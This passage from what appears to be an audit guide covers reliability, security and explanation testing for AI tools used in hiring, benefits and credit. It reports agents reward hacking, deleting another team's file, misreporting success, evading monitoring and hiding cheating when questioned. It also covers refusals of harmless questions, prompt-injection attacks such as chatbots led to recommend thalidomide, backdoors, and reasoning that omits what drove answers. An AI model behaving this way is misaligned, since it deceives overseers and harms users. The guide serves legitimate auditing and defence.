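The trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, so the two groups were otherwise alike. It could therefore measure the overall effect of using AI, including the effect of how radiologists responded to it. An audit of the software's accuracy cannot measure this because it has no record of what would have happened to the same patients without the software.

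Trials have their own limits. This one started in 2021 and its main result came out in 2026, and a developer may replace its software several times in five years. It also tested one way of using AI in one country's screening programme, so a clinic with a different version or fewer radiologists would still need to validate the software locally. For many hiring and benefits tools, nobody has run a trial, so auditors should avoid writing that a tool "improves decisions" when they have measured only its accuracy.

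### How many tests are enough

If an auditor runs n independent tests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a failure rate of p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 300 tests the limit is 1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a year at an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

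The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. An auditor who runs the same question three hundred times learns a lot about that question but very little about others. With a limited budget, an auditor should usually test more cases before repeating each one many times, although some repetition is necessary if the answers vary.

### Consistency across runs

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 language models answer questions that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule about text. The 544 questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Those five averaged 86% when a model had to be right four times on each of a family's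 four variants, or 16 times in all.

Kelly and colleagues score consistency on one question as the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct. A model that gets five of the six runs right has an accuracy of 83% on that question, but its consistency score is 33% because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the incorrect one. They multiply the scores for the four variants to get the score for the family.

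Average accuracy does not reveal these differences because it does not show how errors are spread across questions. Suppose two benefits assistants are both right 96% of the time. One always gets the same 4% of questions wrong, so the agency can find those questions and send them to a person. The other gets a random 4% of its answers to any question wrong, so two claimants in the same position may get different advice, and its chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row is only 52%. The real models showed both patterns. On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

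Small differences in average accuracy can become large when systems must succeed consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when consistency was required. Some of this gap came from refusals to answer harmless questions, which counted as failures.

Each of the 12 best models got only one of the four variants wrong in most of the families where it made any mistake, so testing a single wording would often have missed the problem. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its consistency by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on images. An agency whose assistant reads scanned forms should therefore test it on scans, since good results with typed text may not carry over.

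The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrong, so these numbers do not estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. They also do not show that models are less consistent than people. Individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the original question in each family, but nobody asked them to answer 16 times. An auditor can still use the method on a random sample of real cases.

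### Agents that cheat

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. Agents add another difficulty for auditors because they can pass a test without doing the work. An agent might change the program that scores it or look up the answer. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking. A success rate that counts such runs as successes overstates what the agent can do.

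Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

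Gray Swan sells security services, including private evaluations for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. It says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The gaps between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps could be. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

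Other tests give quite different rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted any action outside a task's scope or against its rules as cheating. In its cybersecurity tests, five models had 475 runs each and tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The institute treats these figures as lower bounds because its AI monitor may have missed some cheating. Axios reports that the models often did not disclose cheating when questioned afterwards, so an auditor should read the record of what an agent did instead of relying on the agent's own account.

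*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how much cheating can inflate a score. On a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks, 22 models had an average pass rate of 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating. Strict instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Kouremetis, who works for the security company Dreadnode, contrasts these results with a study by NIST, the US standards agency, which found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a similar benchmark. The studies used different models and methods, and NIST cautions that its figures include only the cheating its tool detected. Cheating rates are therefore most useful for comparing agents within one test.

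Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a company plans to use agents in teams, auditing one agent alone is not enough.

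### From the test to live use

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which weakens good test results as evidence of how they behave in live use. Auditors therefore also need to look at real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert.

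Live records don't come with correct answers prepared in advance. An auditor can draw a random sample of sessions and have people redo or check the work, without relying on the agent's summary. This is slower than running a benchmark, so the sample will usually be small, and the rule of three limits what the auditor can conclude if the reviewers find nothing wrong.

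## Testing security

In a security test, the auditor tries to find out what a hostile person could make the system do. That person might be an applicant who wants a better score or a thief who wants medical records. A reliability test, by contrast, shows how the system performs when nobody is trying to make it fail.

### The threat model

A security audit starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what access they have and what they want. Without one, "secure" is too vague to test, since hardly any system would withstand an attacker with unlimited access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which sorts attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. An attacker may want to disable the system, make it produce wrong outputs or obtain private information. If the system generates text or images,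 the attacker may also want to bypass the owner's restrictions on use.

For a tool that screens job applications, a short threat model might look like this.

| Attacker | Access | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| A job applicant | Writes a résumé that the tool reads | A higher score |
| An outsider | Sends queries through the public website | Other applicants' records |
| A supplier of training data | Adds or changes examples | Higher scores for people it favours |
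| A junior recruiter | Logs in with an ordinary account | Files that the account should not open |

Each type of attacker needs a different test, because a hiring tool that resists attacks by applicants may still leak records to recruiters. The audit report should therefore name the types of attacker that the auditor did not test for.

The auditor can work with more knowledge of the system than an attacker would have. Attackers may have years to study a system, while the auditor has weeks. Giving the auditor white-box access partly makes up for the shorter time, so it is useful even if outsiders will only ever see inputs and outputs.

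### Classes of weakness

An auditor can use the threat model to decide which kinds of weakness to look for.

- Manipulated inputs: in an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, often without a change that a person would notice. An altered scan might make a model miss a tumour.
- Hidden instructions: prompt injection means giving a language model text that overrides its owner's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, also known as agent hijacking when the target is an agent, the text sits in something the model reads, such as an email or a résumé.
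- Tampered training data: in a poisoning attack, someone inserts or changes training examples to alter what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until it meets a pattern that the attacker chose.
- Extraction: an attacker may recover training data, or work out whether a particular person's record was in it. That alone is sensitive if all the records came from an HIV clinic. Other attacks reveal details of the model itself, or private files that an assistant can open.
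- Ordinary software flaws: these include missing permission checks, leaked passwords and servers without the latest security updates.

Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary security flaws to conventional cybersecurity, but an auditor of a deployed system has to check for them too, because a thief could download the applicants' database through a badly configured server without tricking the model.

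Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. More generally, Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those of modern cryptography. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Penetration tests, red teaming and control reviews

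In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a defined system, under agreed rules about what they may touch. They often combine several small flaws. If they succeed, they show the route they took, for example from the public application form to the applicants' database, and the steps needed to repeat it. This is strong evidence that the route existed on the date of the test.

Red teamers mainly test the AI's behaviour, by hand or with automated tools. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that red teamers often look for an "existence proof", an example that shows a failure is possible. Red teamers can also estimate how often attacks succeed, but only if they define in advance what counts as an attempt and record the unsuccessful attempts too.

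A review of security controls checks whether safeguards exist and whether staff use them. The auditor might pick 30 employees who left last year and check that the company closed their accounts. This check gives evidence about a whole year instead of a single week, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

Poisoning shows why an audit may need more than one method. Testers are unlikely to find a backdoor by trying inputs if they don't know the pattern that triggers it. A control review can at least establish where the training data came from, who could change it, and whether anyone checked the files against the supplier's cryptographic hashes.

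Whatever method they use, testers have to check an attack's effects to confirm that it succeeded. An agent may report that it has sent a secret file without sending anything, or send the file without mentioning it. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked application records, such as outgoing emails and payments, separately from the result reported by the attacking software. It also distinguished failed deliveries from failed attacks, since an agent that never received the malicious text hasn't resisted it.

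Auditors need to contain the systems they test. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions involving real external systems during UK government cybersecurity tests.

### Reporting a success rate

Suppose a hidden instruction has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. In general, with a chance p per attempt and K attempts:

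chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Reporting only the 1% figure would be accurate but misleading if an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. Comparisons can also mislead when attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

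Real attempts often aren't both independent and equally likely to succeed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes a test on five malicious tasks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, all five would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some tasks were much harder than others, so repetition helped less than the formula predicts.

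An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revises its attack after each round. In tests on customer management software, its success rate rose from about 37% in the first round to over 85% within three rounds and nearly 100% after ten. If three attempts were independent and each had a 37% chance of success, at least one would succeed only about 75% of the time. Where possible, an auditor should therefore measure success rates for several numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from one attempt.

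The auditor also has to define what counts as an attempt. In a public competition described below, people made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, because submissions exclude the attacks that people tried and gave up on.

The attackers' skill can matter more than their number of attempts. CAISI first tested an agent based on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with known attacks, the best of which succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks set aside for the final test. An auditor who had used only the known attacks would have greatly underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

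A report should also list which defences were on during testing. A company may run filters around its model, limit how many messages an account can send, or require a person to approve payments. Auditors can test with the live defences to see what an attacker would face today, and test the model without them to see how much depends on a filter that someone could switch off or bypass.

Auditors should report attack success rates separately by how much harm a successful attack would cause. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average across them doesn't show whether the attacks that succeeded were minor or severe. However, breaking results down by harm can make the categories very small. *SIR* (2026) tested newer agents on 50 cases, but had only two to four in some categories, so a single different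 outcome would have moved the success rate in those categories by 25 to 50 percentage points. As with small groups in a bias test, the auditor should give the counts as well as the rates.

Errors in judging success can distort the rate too, especially when real successes are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and an automated judge recognises 90% of real successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be:

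0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% ≈ 5.9%

About five in six of the recorded successes would then be mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. A person should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for every system in the comparison.

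A useful finding might read: "Two experienced testers with an ordinary applicant's access made 500 attempts over five days, with all live filters on. Hidden text raised the applicant's score in six of them, and we confirmed each one in the scoring log." Readers can then judge how much effort the tool withstood.

### Recent tests of assistants and agents

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant patient with nausea, and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without the attack. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and 4 of the 108 controls. In a smaller test, the larger models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5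 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in 14 of 15 attacked conversations.

The threat model required an attacker with enough access to alter the patient's messages on their way to the model, for instance through malicious code in the browser. The conversations were simulated, and a hospital's own assistant might have extra defences. The results therefore show what could happen once an attacker has that access, not how often patients receive such advice.

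The controls were valuable because models can give bad advice without any attack. Two turns after the first recommendation, the models still gave inappropriate opioid advice in 18 of 36 attacked conversations, but also in 10 of 36 controls. Without the controls, an auditor would have attributed all 18 cases to the attack.

The competition mentioned above involved a much larger group of attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks by 464 people on 13 leading models from late 2025. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controlled the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeded if the assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack also succeeded only if the agent's final reply gave the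 user no sign that anything was wrong.

Participants broke through every model's defences, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so real attackers would usually have a harder time. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the effort was uneven, although the organisers hid the models' names.

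Staff from the US and UK government institutes helped write the study, but it is not a fully independent audit, because employees of several developers whose models were in it also helped write it and some of those companies sponsored the competition. Auditors can still use its results on whether attacks that beat one model work on others. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor with a limited budget should probably start with attacks that have beaten well-defended systems.

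An agent can resist every known attack tried on it and still be hijacked by attacks tailored to it, as a government test from July 2026 shows. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese model with publicly available weights. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office, where malicious instructions could arrive by email, calendar event or document. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks, and none succeeded. It then used automated software to develop new attacks for each model it tested. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

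CAISI used a fixed measure of effort in this comparison, the number of candidate attacks, and ran the search five times. But the tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one route. CAISI also tested the American models with the safeguards that the public gets, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Some of the difference may therefore come from filters around the models, which matters to a company that plans to host a model itself.

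### When no attack succeeds

A security test can easily miss a weakness, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. In *GreyZone*, Zhou and colleagues ran four automated red-teaming services against 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a banking assistant. Each service attacked each scenario three times. The best services succeeded in 25.4% of runs, and the worst in 21.0%.

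Together, the services broke 18 of the 46 scenarios, but no single service broke more than 15. Four scenarios were broken only once in 12 runs, so an auditor who had stopped a little earlier might have declared them safe. Nobody knows how many of the other 28 a better attacker would break. Zhou and colleagues write that a negative result does not mean "that the subject agent is secure".

The rule of three from reliability testing is not much help here, because an attacker looks for one unusual input that works and then uses it repeatedly. Three hundred failed attacks put an upper bound on the chance that the same tester's next attack will succeed, but not on the chance that a different tester with a new idea will succeed.

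Auditors can compare how hard systems are to break by giving every system the same attackers, access and number of attempts, and repeating the test. Repetition matters because luck can change the ranking. Over three repetitions in *GreyZone*, one service's total score ranged from 10.25 to 10.75, while another's ranged from 8.50 to 12.50. Their averages were almost equal, so a single repetition could have made either look better.

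Testing with a fixed attack budget can justify a claim like "harder to hijack than last year's version, at this level of effort", but not a claim that the system is secure. The budget can also become too small as attackers improve. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each defence. Auditors could keep an unchanged set of attacks for comparison over time and add new attacks at every audit.

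Auditors can get better evidence of safety by examining what a system is able to do. If a benefits assistant has no permission to change a claimant's bank details, a hidden instruction alone can't make it do so. The auditor can check this by trying the change directly from the assistant's own account. The result depends on ordinary access controls, which are easier to verify than a model's response to every possible sentence. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text out of decisions about what to do next.

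### Disclosing security flaws

Auditors can usually publish a bias finding straight away, but publishing a working attack can hurt people by letting others use it. Security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the organisation that can fix the flaw and the two agree on a publication date. Ninety days is a common deadline in the software industry. The deadline pushes companies to fix flaws they would otherwise leave alone, and an auditor can shorten it if criminals are already using the attack.

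It may be unclear who can fix the flaw in an AI system. For example, an employer may rent a hiring tool that a vendor built on another company's model. The employer can switch the tool off, the vendor can change its filters or permissions, and only the model's developer can retrain the model. Attacks on one model often work on others, so other developers may need a warning too. Some weaknesses have no complete fix, so the deadline may have to apply to limiting the damage, such as by removing the tool's access to sensitive files.

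The audit contract should settle these matters before testing begins, including whom the auditor may tell if the company does nothing. Researchers without a contract also have to consider the legal risks of testing uninvited. If testers come across real people's records, they should copy no more than they need to prove the flaw. If an intruder has already taken such records, a company covered by EU data protection law generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the authority.

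Dziemian and colleagues published the test software without most of the successful attacks, but released 95 that had worked on an open-weight model and on none of the closed ones. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the US and UK government institutes received everything. Lee and colleagues published only redacted examples of their medical attacks, and offered the full text to journal editors and qualified reviewers under controlled conditions.

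An auditor of a hiring or benefits tool could divide the findings in a similar way.

| Public report | Confidential annex for the company and the regulator |
|---|---|
| The threat model, the versions tested and the types of defence in use | The exact settings of the defences |
| Attempts, successes and the kind of harm | The full text of working attacks and the steps to repeat them |
| Whether the company has fixed each serious flaw | The location of any flaw that remains open |
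| That testers reached personal data, and of what kind | Logs that prove it, with names removed where possible |

The regulator needs the annex because it has to reproduce a finding to check it. It also needs a secure way to receive and store the annex, since a collection of working attacks on public services would be an attractive target. Both documents should omit any passwords and keys that testers discover, and the company should replace those credentials at once.

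Security shouldn't be an excuse for hiding the existence of a serious flaw, whatever the general redaction rules allow. If a benefits agency can't fix a leak by the deadline, claimants have a strong interest in knowing that their records are at risk, even if the report doesn't say where the leak is. The agency can often protect those records sooner by switching off the vulnerable feature, which also makes it safer to publish the report.

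## Testing explanations

An applicant who is refused a loan will usually want to know why, and an official who relies on a tool needs to know whether the reasons it gives are true. Auditors test an explanation by checking whether the factors it names produced the decision. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models, describes two ways an explanation can fail. It can give reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that influenced it.

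### Three meanings of explainability

People use the word "explainability" for three different things.

- A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, such as a short table of points.
- An attribution method assigns a weight to each input after the decision. Companies use these methods for models that are too complicated to read.
- A stated reason is what a lender or agency tells the person affected, often in a standard phrase such as "length of employment".

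*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* quotes one definition that could cover all three: the ability to present something to a human in understandable terms. A vendor's claim that its tool is "explainable" is therefore too vague to audit.

A lender can also send out bad reasons despite having a good attribution method. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study of US credit models, describes how lenders translate a model's inputs into a few standard phrases. A model may have hundreds of inputs, and a notice usually gives no more than four reasons, so the translation loses information. FinRegLab did not test this step, but an auditor can do so by taking a random sample of notices and tracing each phrase back to the inputs behind it.

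### Feature attribution and counterfactuals

Shapley values, a common form of feature attribution, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the inputs take the place of the players. The method starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant, replaces the baseline's inputs with the real applicant's one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The order of replacement can affect the result, so the method averages over every possible order.

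Suppose a model deducts 60 points only from people who have both a missed payment and a new credit line. The applicant has both, and the baseline has neither. Changing the first of these inputs from the baseline's value to the applicant's has no effect on the score, and changing the second then lowers it by 60 points. Each input comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of −30. The values of all the inputs always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Three inputs have six possible orders, but 20 inputs have more than two quintillion, so with that many, software has to estimate the values.

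LIME, another popular method, makes many small changes to an applicant's details and records the model's outputs. It then fits a simple formula that imitates the model for similar applicants. If the formula imitates the model poorly, its weights don't reliably explain the model's outputs.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "we would have approved you if you had missed no payments". This is often more useful to an applicant than a list of weights. But most decisions have several counterfactuals, and some are useless as advice because they depend on things the applicant can't change, such as age or past missed payments.

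### A worked example

Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 620:

Score = 600 + 20 × years employed − 40 × missed payments − 30 × new credit lines

An applicant has three years of employment, two missed payments and one new credit line. The lender refuses the loan and says the applicant's employment was too short. To check this explanation, the auditor changes one factor at a time.

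| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 + 60 − 80 − 30 = 550 | Refuse |
| Five years employed instead of three | 590 | Refuse |
| No new credit line | 580 | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 630 | Approve |

The stated reason is misleading. An applicant who believed it might stay in the same job for two more years, apply again and be rejected again because of the missed payments.

Employment still matters, since 6.5 years would bring the score to exactly 620. An auditor could make almost any factor look decisive by changing it enough, so auditors should choose the size of each change in advance, for example by moving every factor to its typical value among approved applicants.

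Attribution has a similar weakness because the result depends on the baseline. In a formula like this one, where the points for each factor add up, each Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the baseline's points. Suppose applicants who barely pass average four years of employment, half a missed payment and one new credit line, for a score of 630. All applicants together average seven years, one missed payment and one new line, for a score of 670.

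| Factor | Applicant's points | Shortfall against those who barely pass | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Missed payments | −80 | 60 | 40 |
| New credit lines | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 80 | 120 |

Both comparisons are calculated correctly, but missed payments rank first in one and employment ranks first in the other. The group that barely passed is the better baseline for someone who wants to know how to get approved. In both comparisons, missed payments lower the applicant's score by at least 40 points, so a notice that mentions only employment leaves out a major reason.

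### How to test an explanation

Most real models are harder to check by hand. FinRegLab tested explanation tools on 3,000 applicants who would have been refused a credit card because a model estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Each tool identified the four factors that had counted most against each applicant. The researchers then changed those factors in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded how often this turned a refusal into an approval.

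The researchers also looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named factors. If those factors explain the refusal, the model should refuse these applicants too. For comparison, the researchers ran both tests with four factors chosen at random. The table gives average results for the more complex models they built.

| How the tool chose the four factors | Refusals reversed by changing them | Look-alikes the model would approve |
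|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values against the applicant | 13% | 4% |
| LIME | 3% | 28% |
| At random | 2% | 33% |

By these measures, LIME was barely better than chance. Even the best tool's factors reversed only 15% of refusals, but this does not show that its explanations were false. The complex models used 652 inputs, so changing four of them could seldom move a prediction far, and some applicants were far below the cut-off. Financial details also tend to change together. Someone who pays off a card usually lowers several inputs at once, whereas the test changed only the named ones. Look-alikes resemble the applicant in many of these related inputs, which helps explain why the model refused nearly all the look-alikes. An auditor should run both tests and always include the random comparison.

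Some tools ranked factors by the size of their Shapley values, regardless of whether each factor had hurt or helped the applicant. These tools did much worse on the complex models, presumably because some of the "reasons for refusal" they gave were points in the applicant's favour.

Auditors can also use near-identical cases to test whether an explanation is stable. If two applicants' incomes differ by a few pounds and they get the same decision, they should normally get the same reasons. When the reasons differ, the auditor should find out whether the model has a threshold between the two cases or the explanation method is erratic. Two good explanation methods can also disagree about the same applicant, because related inputs may contain much the same information.

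FinRegLab could only compare tools with each other and with chance, because nobody knew the true reasons for the complex models' predictions. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing a model with a known formula, running the company's explanation method on it and checking whether the method finds the factors that matter. The test model has to be realistically complex. On a simple model with 44 inputs, changing the factors that LIME named reversed 16% of refusals, about five times its rate on the complex models. A vendor that validated LIME only on the simple model would have overestimated how well it works on complex ones.

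The auditor can also test whether the explanations help people predict the tool's decisions. One group sees a set of past decisions with explanations, and another sees the same decisions without them. Both groups then predict the tool's decisions on new cases. Suppose people get 60% right without explanations and 75% right with them, over 200 predictions in each group. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24 if the predictions are independent. The interval would be wider if each person made many predictions. The new cases should include some in which the tool makes surprising decisions, since people can guess the obvious ones without explanations. Asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for this test, because a false explanation can be clear and satisfying.

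### Explanations that hide the real reason

A company that controls both the model and the explanation can make a biased decision look fair. One experiment on the COMPAS data showed that LIME and SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, can both fail to detect a model's bias. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that some combinations of the two methods were substantially better at detecting the bias. Auditors should therefore use more than one method and run the methods themselves instead of accepting the company's output.

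A person who receives an explanation is much less able to test it than an auditor is. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames something else, such as their shoes. A customer who sees only one refusal cannot tell whether the bouncer lets in other people with the same shoes.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a person who receives one decision and one explanation from a remote service cannot determine whether the service used a forbidden factor. For any decision, some rule that uses only permitted factors would have produced the same result. The explanation can describe the person correctly and be consistent with the decision without being the reason for it.

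Comparing cases can expose a false explanation. If two applications match on every permitted factor but get different decisions, something else must have affected the outcome. Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how hard such pairs are to find, using 30 small neural networks trained on a German credit dataset. They treated four factors as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and combined sex and marital status. Replacing all four with another person's details changed the decision in 4.25% of cases, and replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

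They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of catching the model. The average rates imply fewer, about 106 and 1,700, but both are far too many for one rejected customer. A more heavily biased model would be easier to catch. The service could also block someone who sends so many applications.

Customers could instead pool their decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that are supposed to hold for a given range of similar people. An auditor can test such an explanation by checking whether it fits the decisions made about other people in the range, but finding enough of them is difficult. If a range covers half of all applicants on each of 20 unrelated inputs, only about one applicant in a million (2²⁰) falls within it on all 20, so even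 a large campaign group might not find a second person to compare.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that explanations of complicated models can be tested only by an auditor with more access to the model. Their proof does not cover Shapley values, which do not specify a range of similar people. They also point out that an explanation can pass their test and still mislead in some other way.

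In experiments in *XAudit* (2022), honest explanations significantly reduced the number of queries an auditor needed, but the study left incorrect explanations to future work. An auditor can use a company's explanations to decide where to look, then confirm the result by changing the system's inputs directly.

### The stated reasoning of language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A hiring tool might write that a candidate lacks management experience and then recommend rejection. This explanation is more text from the same model and may leave out what drove the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

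Researchers often test a model's explanations by planting a hint. They add a suggested answer to a question and see whether the model switches to it. If it does, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", a model worked backwards and produced an intermediate value that would lead to 4. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but auditors can repeat the test on any model.

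A model's written reasoning sometimes reflects how it reached its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that the reasoning is more faithful in models trained to reason, though still far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. It also cites work showing that a model can keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. The steps of a long benefits calculation are therefore probably better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a paragraph justifying a quick rating of a résumé.

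Researchers test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, add mistakes or reword it. An auditor could change "three years' experience" to "eight" in the reasoning and let the model continue. If the recommendation stays the same across many cases, the model probably isn't relying on that statement. The auditor must be able to edit the reasoning, which many commercial services do not allow.

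An auditor with less access can edit a person's application instead. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implied. For example, if the stated reason for rejecting someone was the lack of a licence, adding the licence should affect the decision.

That test won't reveal factors that the reasoning never mentions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for these factors in hiring, loan and university admission decisions, using 2,500 invented applications for the loan task. It changes a characteristic, tests whether the decisions shift, and reports a hidden bias only if the models' reasoning does not mention the characteristic. In the hiring task, it excluded some effects of gender and race because the models had mentioned those characteristics.

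The statistics are simple enough for an ordinary audit. Suppose adding a career break to a large set of résumés changes 40 decisions, 30 from acceptance to rejection and 10 the other way. If the break had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The auditor then reads the tool's reasoning for the 30 new rejections. If only three mention the break, the official who reads that reasoning will seldom learn that the break affects the tool's decisions.

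Auditors have good reason to investigate when a model's reasoning mentions a forbidden factor, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the model ignored that factor. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because they omit key factors from their reasoning.

### What the law requires

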